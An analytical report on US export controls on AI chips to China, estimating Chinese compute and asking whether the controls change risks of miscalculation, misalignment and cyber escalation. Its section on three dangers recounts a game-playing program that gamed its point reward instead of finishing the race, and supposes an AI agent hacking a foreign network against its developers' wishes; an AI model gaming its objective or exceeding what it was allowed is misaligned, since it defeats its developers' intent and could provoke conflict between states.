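# Restricting China's access to AI computing power: does it raise or lower the risk of miscalculation, misalignment and cyber escalation?

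## The chip controls, the three dangers and the two arguments

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. American officials justify these chip controls mainly by pointing to how China's armed forces could use AI. Supporters outside government add that slowing China's progress towards dangerous systems gives defenders and safety researchers more time. Critics answer that the controls push China to build a separate AI industry that outsiders can neither observe nor influence, which makes misjudged threats, cyberattacks and rushed, careless AI development more likely.

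### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and running one mostly means multiplying tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few of these multiplications at a time, while an AI chip does many thousands at once. Developers link thousands of these chips into a single machine. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), a design that the American company Nvidia first sold for video games.

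Compute is the processing power that the chips supply, and a model needs it for both training and inference. In training, the developer feeds the model text and other data and adjusts its numbers until its predictions improve. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Inference is the running of the finished model, and every answer uses some compute. Del Sozzo et al. (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, attribute the demand for compute in both stages to competition among companies and among countries.

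A laboratory with few chips therefore trains a given model later, or trains a weaker one, and runs fewer copies of whatever it has trained. The limit on copies matters more now that models work as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and use far more compute than a chatbot's reply. Research slows too, because engineers test new ideas by training small models. American companies are also short of chips. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that chip production has become the binding constraint on the growth of AI computing.

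### The rules since 2022

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports, issued the first rules to limit China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. It was clear from the start that good uses would be hard to separate from bad, because the same chips serve both. GAO's *Export Controls* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, gives the examples of medical diagnosis and modelling nuclear explosions.

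The 2022 rules restricted chips partly according to how fast they exchange data with other chips, and Nvidia soon designed versions for China with slower links. On 17 October 2023 the Bureau changed the test to performance density, roughly the processing power per unit of chip area. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the Bureau also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries because Chinese buyers were using third countries to get round the rules.

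In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to control the supply of AI chips worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers, with exemptions for close allies and small orders. It also put the weights (the trained parameters) of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes this as the move "from chips to weights". Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided", Semafor reported in *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The Trump administration never enforced it. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule (*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026).

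In April 2025, a month before that withdrawal, the same administration had stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to fit under the 2023 limits. The H20 is slow at arithmetic, but its fast memory suits inference. Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). But by September 2025 the administration was planning to let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

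On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip. A rule followed on 13 January 2026, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) lists the conditions: the sale must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, the buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. None of these conditions concerns how the buyer develops or secures its AI models. The reopening did not restore the trade. In November 2026, Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* still described Nvidia as shut out of China's domestic market.

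Throughout this period, Chinese companies could rent time in Malaysia or Singapore on the chips they were barred from importing, because the Bureau had long advised that selling computing capacity is not an export. Singh cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026.

The rule of 16 November 2026 addresses this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores close to 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s, the figure given in The Vanguard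 USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count as one. The requirement also applies when a foreign operator trains models on the chips and supplies those models to a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion to China. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to obtain a licence. Nobody can therefore measure the effect on rented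 compute before mid-February 2027. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

The rule's legal basis is open to question. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had backed a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. The Bureau's announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, and the law firm reads this as a sign of a split inside the government.

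### Three dangers

Miscalculation is a harmful decision by a government that rests on a wrong estimate of a rival's strength, intentions or actions. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that one official later concluded this was a sales pitch. An American crash programme based on that claim would have been a miscalculation, and a damaging one if China had responded with a real programme of its own.

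Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. In a harmless case from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, assuming this would lead it to finish the race. Instead, the program circled a lagoon indefinitely, hitting the same targets for points while its boat caught fire and crashed into others. The fear is that far more capable systems will pursue a mistaken aim just as persistently, and that people will be unable to stop them.

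Cyber escalation occurs when cyberattacks between states become more frequent or severe, or lead to armed conflict. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* mentions that investigators have caught Chinese hackers inside American power grids, water utilities, ports and pipelines. A cyberattack would lead to armed conflict if, for example, such hackers cut the power to a city during a crisis and Washington responded with missiles.

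The dangers can also combine. If an AI agent broke into a foreign network against its developers' wishes, the targeted government might mistake it for an attack ordered by a rival.

### The alternatives to the controls

Judging whether the controls raise or lower these risks means comparing the danger with them to the danger without them. There are several alternatives to the controls. Washington could allow free sale, and Chinese companies would buy whatever chips they could afford. It could license the sale of older chips, keeping the newest generation at home and allowing sales of the previous one, which is roughly what the H200 rule permits. Or it could let China have chips in exchange for commitments, such as safety testing, inspections or limits on military use.

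An argument can work against one of these alternatives but not another. Free sale would do the most to keep Chinese developers on American hardware, but it would also give Chinese hackers the most compute. Sale for commitments might ease both worries if someone could verify the commitments. The date also matters, because Chinese chipmakers have spent four years preparing to do without Nvidia, and lifting the controls in December 2026 would not return them to where they stood in 2022.

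### The exchange between Huang and Patel

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel debated the two arguments with Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, in an April interview, *Jensen Huang* (2026). Days earlier, the American company Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Patel said he had not made up his mind about chip sales and was playing devil's advocate.

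Patel argued that American laboratories will reach dangerous capabilities first because they have more compute, which is an input to both training and inference. They can then repair vulnerable software before anyone else has a comparable model. Even after China trains such a model, he argued, a shortage of chips will limit how many copies it can run, and a million automated hackers are far more dangerous than a thousand. He thought China's abundance of skilled researchers makes the chips more important, because compute is what those researchers lack, as the heads of Chinese laboratories have complained. His argument doesn't depend on a threshold beyond which China becomes dangerous, because each additional chip helps China a little.

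Huang disputed that China is short of computing power. He argued that it has plentiful energy, its own chip factories and half the world's AI researchers, and that it can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. In his view, China had already passed whatever threshold Patel was worried about. He thought that treating China as an enemy would make the world less safe, and that conversation between American and Chinese researchers about what not to use AI for was "glaringly missing". He also warned against creating two ecosystems, one of open models that run best on Chinese hardware and one of closed models that run on American hardware. If Nvidia couldn't sell to China, he argued, the sales would go to Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, and pay for the growth of a rival industry.

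Patel asked how Chinese chips could be an adequate substitute if Chinese buyers would still prefer Nvidia's. Huang replied that people without a better choice take the one they have, and that Nvidia's chips are better because they are easier to program. This answers the charge of contradiction but weakens his case on the main point, because engineers get more useful work out of chips that are easier to program. Huang went on to say, "of course we're going to send them compute." The two men therefore agreed that sales would add to China's computing power, but disagreed about how much the addition matters and whether the benefits outweigh it.

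The benefits Huang described were mostly commercial: market share, developers' loyalty, and technical standards in the Middle East and Africa. When Patel asked how building on American technology would stop a Chinese laboratory from launching attacks, Huang said there was "no guarantee either way". Only his points about the loss of dialogue and the division into two ecosystems bear directly on the three dangers, and he developed neither at length. ChinaTalk judged his hope for dialogue naive, noting that an understanding on cyber conduct between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping had lasted perhaps three months. Misalignment hardly came up, apart from Huang's remark that many AI agents would watch over each powerful one and that building these monitoring agents depends on open models.

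### Who else holds these views, and what they stand to gain

Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, opposes the controls because of the risks he thinks they create. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which draws on his work with the technology entrepreneur Alvin Graylin, he argues that secrecy and a lack of dialogue will leave each government guessing how close the other is to AGI. That uncertainty could tempt either to attack data centres, or Beijing to move against Taiwan. He also argues that the world cannot agree on safety rules without China, and that American policy has blocked progress towards them. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a related spiral, in which each new American restriction prompts Beijing to seek leverage elsewhere.

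On the other side, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that selling the chips amounts to "mortgaging our future as a country". He has argued that a coalition of democracies should build AI quickly and deny its rivals the hardware. Triolo points out that in 2017 Amodei warned of a US–China race as a "perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), focuses on the military side. He and his colleague Cole McFaul have drawn attention to purchase orders for Nvidia hardware by China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, calls compute China's main chokepoint. Lisa Su, who runs AMD, takes a position in between. She told Axios that the most advanced chips should remain controlled while American companies sell others abroad.

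Most of these parties have a stake in the policy. Nvidia sells the chips. It also gains when American businesses adopt Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because those businesses need hardware to run them. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that the controls hold back. It also buys large amounts of compute, which is scarce, so it has reason to prefer that chips stay in the United States. Huang complained to Patel that the policy served "one company". The federal government would have profited from the plan to take 15% of sales. CSET has received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic. The same foundation is the main funder of Transformer, which published one of the sharper attacks on the idea of a race. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reported that Huang resigned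 in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

Yi-Ling Liu's attack in Transformer rests on *When the chips are down* (April 2026), a paper she wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim about how technology companies have helped spread the story of a race with China. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. Opponents of a California bill on safety testing gave the same warning in 2024. OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every request. On chips, the story has been used to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration, with Anthropic's approval, took winning to mean keeping chips from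 China, while the Trump administration, with Nvidia's approval, has often taken it to mean selling American technology as widely as possible.

This history is a good reason to check claims about Chinese intentions, though convenient claims can still be true. Liu's more direct evidence is that China's AI+ Initiative, its main national AI plan, never mentions AGI, and that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise compute. She also acknowledges that the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they are pursuing AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even a false claim that China is racing could come true, since China may feel compelled to race if the claim is widely believed.

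### How fewer chips could change the risk

- Chinese laboratories train dangerous models later, which leaves others more time to prepare.
- Chinese users run fewer copies of the models they have, including copies that carry out cyberattacks.
- The PLA gets less AI, or gets it later.
- Chinese chipmakers gain customers and state support, and the shortage shrinks.
- Chinese companies and agencies turn to smuggling, theft, sabotage or distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.
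- The two countries' AI industries separate, and each government knows less about what the other can do.
- A government that fears falling permanently behind considers a preventive attack, meaning an attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, or a move against Taiwan.
- A longer American lead gives developers room to be careful, or the pressure to catch up leads Chinese developers to cut corners on safety.
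- The controls give Washington something to trade for an agreement on AI risk, or they sour the talks that could produce one.

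## How much computing power the controls take away, and whether they speed up Chinese chipmaking

Chinese developers get computing power from Chinese chip factories, legal imports, smugglers, and data centres abroad that rent it out. Only the legal imports are reliably documented, so any total is an estimate. Analysts usually express it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would perform as many operations a second. The unit ignores memory speed, which often limits inference, so it undervalues some chips. The H20, for example, counts as about 15% of an H100 despite its strength in inference.

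### China's computing power by source

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, is the most detailed public count. It puts China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's supply. A colleague of the author separately estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its known models, and reached nearly the same number.

| Source of compute, April 2026 | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
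|---|---|---|
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The ranges for smuggled and rented chips are wide because ChinaTalk had to simulate both from scattered reports. It raised its estimate for smuggled chips in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of news about one alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

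*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models, gives a higher median estimate for smuggling of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. Customs records also suggest a large trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

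Huawei is by far the largest Chinese chipmaker. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's output for the year is about 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power.

The tightest limit on Huawei is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Chinese manufacturers have only begun to make it in quantity. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips, about 240,000 will use Chinese HBM and 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory. The other 510,000 depend on foreign HBM that Chinese companies either stockpiled before American controls on it took effect in December 2024 or smuggled in. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around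 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

Huawei's processors are also weaker than Nvidia's. American controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines from SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, and SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a given area as Taiwan's TSMC does for Nvidia.

Other estimates of Huawei's output are lower still. Feith cites the Institute for Progress, which expected Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips in 2026, or very roughly 210,000 to 540,000 H100s. Even with deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's factories, the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei would produce only 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The estimates of Huawei's output differ by a factor of four, but all are a tiny fraction of Nvidia's.

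Estimates of the share of China's computing power that is rented have changed during the year. ChinaTalk put it at more than a third in April. By November, using a new model, its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put the share at about a fifth, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which implies a total near 6 million. The most often quoted estimate, a quarter by the end of 2026, comes from the Institute for Progress, which starts from a smaller total of 4.6 million, with 1 million rented. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that the institute expected a total of 8.8 million in 2027, with 2.8 million rented. Cassia King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, thought rentals could already be adding more than 60% to the computing power China has at home.

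Rented chips matter more for training than these shares suggest, because they are newer and in larger clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips supply a third of the Chinese compute suitable for training frontier models, the most capable ones. Most of the sites that Epoch AI has linked to Chinese tenants are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chinese companies can get those chips only by renting or smuggling them.

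Chinese companies own some of the chips abroad. For about a year from May 2025, a gap in the Commerce Department's rules let their foreign subsidiaries buy top chips. An industry source quoted in The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* guessed that hundreds of thousands were shipped this way before the department closed the gap.

The Chinese government put the country's "intelligent computing power" at 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*. One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second, about what an H100 performs with 16-bit numbers. If officials counted 16-bit operations, China had the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counted inside the country a few months later.

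Estimates of China's share of the world total differ more. Epoch AI's customs data suggest that since 2022 about 10% of AI compute has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put China's share at 21% and the United States' at 46% in a speech covered in Global Times' *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026). His figures were for computing capacity in general, which may explain much of the difference.

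### Licences and deliveries

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the government's licensing records for AI chips. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the approved chips would have provided roughly as much computing power as Huawei's entire output for the year.

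Hardly any of the approved chips arrived. By May, about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy the H200, but none had received one. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports both). The records mark large approved orders as "not shipped", including orders for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China. Estimates of Chinese computing power in 2026 should therefore count these licences as adding almost nothing.

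Lawfare uses a separate figure of "nearly 900,000" for the most that the January 2026 rule would allow, since the rule caps sales to China at half of each chip's American sales.

### Matching an American cluster with Huawei chips

Nvidia's Huang told Patel that China could make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, because it has plentiful energy to run them.

A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s, a Blackwell chip, has the computing power of about 250,000 H100s, since each B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s. Huawei's Ascend 910C is worth about 0.77 of an H100, so matching the cluster on paper takes about 326,000 of them.

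Huawei sells the 910C in a 384-chip system called CloudMatrix, so 326,000 chips would fill about 850 systems. Each system draws a little over half a megawatt, based on the power figures in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, so the whole cluster would need about 465 megawatts. A CloudMatrix uses four times the power of Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. At that rate, the American cluster would draw about 190 megawatts.

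The extra 275 megawatts is a lot of electricity, but China can afford it. At $56 a megawatt-hour, the price Tom's Hardware gives for some Chinese regions, it would cost about $135 million a year. That is less than 1% of what a site to match the American cluster would cost. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). At the same cost per H100-equivalent, the matching site would cost nearly $20 billion.

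So Huang is right that energy need not hold China back, but China also needs enough chips. The 326,000 chips in the example are three quarters of the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Their combined computing power equals about three and a half months of Huawei's total output, or four days of Nvidia's.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, made the same point in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. He and his colleagues modelled Chinese capacity on the assumption that Huawei could link its chips without loss. They still found a large shortfall, because the company could not build enough racks.

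In practice, Huawei's systems lose some performance. It plans to ship systems of 8,192 chips at the end of 2026, but it cannot connect every chip to every other at full speed, so performance will depend on how well the software keeps related work on nearby chips. Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

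Huang's argument is stronger for inference, where memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, offers about as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. So a Chinese company that can get the chips loses less by buying from Huawei if it mainly wants to run models than if it wants to train them.

### What a ban takes away and what leaks back

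How much computing power the controls take away depends on what policy would replace them. If chips were sold freely, Chinese companies' budgets would limit how many they bought. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that China's largest technology companies would spend about $102 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against $764 billion for the American ones. If the Chinese companies spent half of that on B300s at roughly $40,000 each, they would get nearly 1.3 million chips, equal to about 4.3 million H100s. Huawei's output for the year is equal to 880,000 H100s. On these rough assumptions, a ban without leaks would deprive China of about 3.4 million H100-equivalents a year, which is most of what it could otherwise add.

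The same figures suggest that China would trail even without controls, since American companies outspend Chinese ones by about seven to one. The world's chip factories are also full, so some of the chips sold to China would otherwise have gone to other customers.

China still gets a lot of American computing power despite the controls. The Institute for Progress expected China's total to grow by 4.2 million H100-equivalents between 2026 and 2027, with American-designed chips providing about 65% of the 2027 total. If that was right, China was on course to regain much of the computing power the ban removes through smuggling, renting and licensed sales. The November 2026 rule on remote access could therefore make more difference than the licences. ChinaTalk estimates that each tenth of China's rented compute the rule stops would set China's supply of frontier-grade compute back by slightly more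 than a month as of the end of 2028.

The effect will depend on enforcement. ChinaTalk points to an exemption for chips that only run recommendation systems, which might cover much of what ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rents in Johor. It also notes that the rule does not yet cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia.

There were signs that computing power was scarce in China even before the rule came out. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported black-market prices of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s. In late November, sources told Reuters that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule, and one of them thought the new restrictions could push it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it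 loses all its overseas compute. Both reports appear in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin). The sources are unnamed, and some may want the rule relaxed. American companies' efforts to stop distillation may also account for part of the delay.

### The lead in capability

A country's lead in computing power can differ in size from its lead in models. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The Institute for Progress uses the same index and estimates the gap at about six and a half months, although it also estimates that the United States has 16 times as much compute for training.

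In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came closer to the best American systems than Washington had expected and cost much less to use. American policymakers discussed restricting Chinese models. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad. Some accused Moonshot of training on restricted chips in Thailand and copying from American models. China's embassy called the accusations unfounded, and Moonshot credited K3's gains to a new architecture.

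Heffernan reports that a joint American and British assessment then found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest American models in cyber capabilities. The size of the American lead thus depends on the skill being measured, since a model can come close on general benchmarks and still lag well behind in cyber, one of the areas that worry governments most.

Sixteen times the compute gives a lead of only half a year, partly because returns to compute diminish and partly because Chinese laboratories can learn from American models' outputs. The Institute for Progress estimates that without such learning, the lead would be about 13 months. On that estimate, if each of the four doublings counts equally, halving an opponent's compute would add only about three months to the lead, even though it is a drastic measure.

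Following also takes fewer resources than going first. According to Epoch AI, some laboratories with little compute keep up by improving their algorithms and data faster than richer rivals do, some by reproducing those rivals' discoveries, and some by distillation. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation cancels about half of the 13 months. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that because most Chinese laboratories publish their models, the country can innovate close to the frontier despite its shortage of compute.

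Finally, a country can concentrate its chips on a single training run, which needs only a small part of the national total. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls therefore affect any single model less than the industry as a whole. Lennart Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, predicted in 2025 that Chinese models would draw level that year while the United States kept far more total compute. They did not quite draw level on Epoch AI's index, but his distinction between model quality and total compute holds up. A chip shortage affects the quality of China's best model less than the number of copies and experiments its laboratories can run.

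### Whether the controls created the drive for self-sufficiency

Huang warns that the controls will build up a rival to Nvidia. He assumes that China would otherwise have kept buying American chips. Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing had decided to replace those chips long before the controls and would have done so anyway.

China's ambition to make its own chips is older than the controls. Beijing set up a national investment fund for chipmaking in 2014, and a year later its Made in China 2025 plan called for replacing foreign components with Chinese ones. McGuire says that by 2019 Huawei had designed what was, on paper, the most powerful AI chip in the world.

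But TSMC manufactured that chip in Taiwan. In 2020 Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC, and according to McGuire, Huawei made no more AI chips until 2024, when it released a substantially worse one. The episode supports both sides of the argument, because American restrictions set Huawei back by years but also forced it to manufacture in China.

The controls changed more for Chinese AI companies than for their government. A developer that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes how scarcity forces these companies to choose between faster progress on models now and protection against sanctions later. After its failure with R2, DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027. Other large companies still depend on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, for most of their training.

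Such moves could make further moves more likely. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading AI companies push it to its limits and expose its faults. Epoch AI thinks Chinese laboratories could do the same for Huawei, now that the controls are shifting more of their work to its systems, though it judges this process to be at an early stage. The newsletter Geopolitechs argues that once customers and programmers are used to Chinese systems, Nvidia might be shut out of the market even if Washington dropped every restriction.

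President Trump cleared Nvidia's H200 chip for sale to China in December 2025. Chinese authorities then asked the big technology companies to consider domestic chips first, Asia Times reports. Customs officers were told to block the H200. Beijing also told companies to keep their Nvidia purchases for operations overseas, but the American licences required the chips to stay inside China, so no buyer could satisfy both governments. In April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from the H200 in China, according to the newsletter AI Central.

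Supporters of the controls can point out that China had the chance to keep depending on American chips and turned it down. If Beijing will not let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips, allowing sales cannot keep those companies using them, and Huang's main argument for sales fails.

Opponents can answer that Beijing made this choice after three years of controls. Washington had abruptly stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, hidden ways to track or disable the chip. Nvidia denied there were any. A government that expects its supplier to cut it off again, or to spy on it, has good reason to refuse the next offer. The refusal in 2026 therefore cannot show what Beijing would have done without the controls.

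Chinese companies still appear to want American chips, although some commentators have taken the tiny deliveries as a sign that they don't. After the January 2026 rule, Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million H200s at about $27,000 each, when Nvidia had some 700,000 in stock, according to Reuters figures cited by Forkast. Buyers may have padded their orders in the hope of getting a share, but they plainly wanted the chips, and their government blocked deliveries. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic products will take nearly 90% of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. That share is weak evidence of which chips customers prefer, because deliveries of American chips are blocked from both sides.

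The controls probably hastened a policy that already existed, mainly by getting reluctant companies to follow it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that China was aggressively pursuing self-sufficiency in semiconductors. Nothing in the H200 episode suggests that new American sales would make China stop.

It is unclear how much China's haste can speed up its chipmaking, because the controls also cover the machines and memory that a chip industry needs. Huawei can already sell every good chip it makes, and more customers would not get it more high-bandwidth memory. Keeping or lifting the ban on Nvidia's chips will therefore make little difference to Huawei's production over the next year or two. The ban does give Huawei higher prices, more practice with demanding users, and a stronger case for state money.

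These advantages should matter more as Chinese memory production grows. Huawei has already brought forward its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to the start of 2027, ServerNews reports. Even so, in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of the number Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, while China's industry becomes less vulnerable to supply cutoffs. Triolo calls 2027 the critical year, when it should become clear whether Huawei's systems can sustain the long training runs that a leading model requires.

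## Whether fewer chips slow the Chinese military's use of AI

The PLA calls the current stage of its modernisation "intelligentization". It wants AI to turn large amounts of information into quicker decisions and more accurate strikes. Its requests for proposals from suppliers give the most detailed public view of what this involves. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024.

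Many requests concerned intelligence analysis. The PLA wanted software to translate foreign broadcasts, recognise leaders' voices, and combine satellite, radar and sonar data to find ships and submarines. It also wanted decision-support systems, which gather information for commanders and suggest what to do, including one to predict the course of political events from public sources. Other requests were for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and for simulations, including a model of how influence campaigns spread online.

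Most of these projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they look like trials. The requests do not show what suppliers delivered or whether the systems worked, and classified projects are missing.

### How much compute each use needs

The nature of the tasks and the size of a few orders allow a rough ranking of military uses of AI by the computing power they need. Recognising objects in images needs the least, because a small vision model, once trained, can run on a modest chip inside a drone or camera. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, argues for tighter controls but concedes that computer vision often doesn't need advanced chips.

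Language models need more computing power. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that in May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s to study electromagnetic and infrared modelling with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a smaller one from Alibaba. At 16 bits per parameter, the larger model fills about 140 gigabytes of memory, which two H100s can just hold, so sixteen could run up to eight copies. That is plenty for a research group, but a military that wanted such models to process all its sensor feeds around the clock would need far more chips.

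Simulation can use almost any amount of compute, because engineers can always test another variation. In July 2024 a PLA unit asked for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, equivalent to running about 1,100 processor cores for a year. The supplier also had to be able to provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips.

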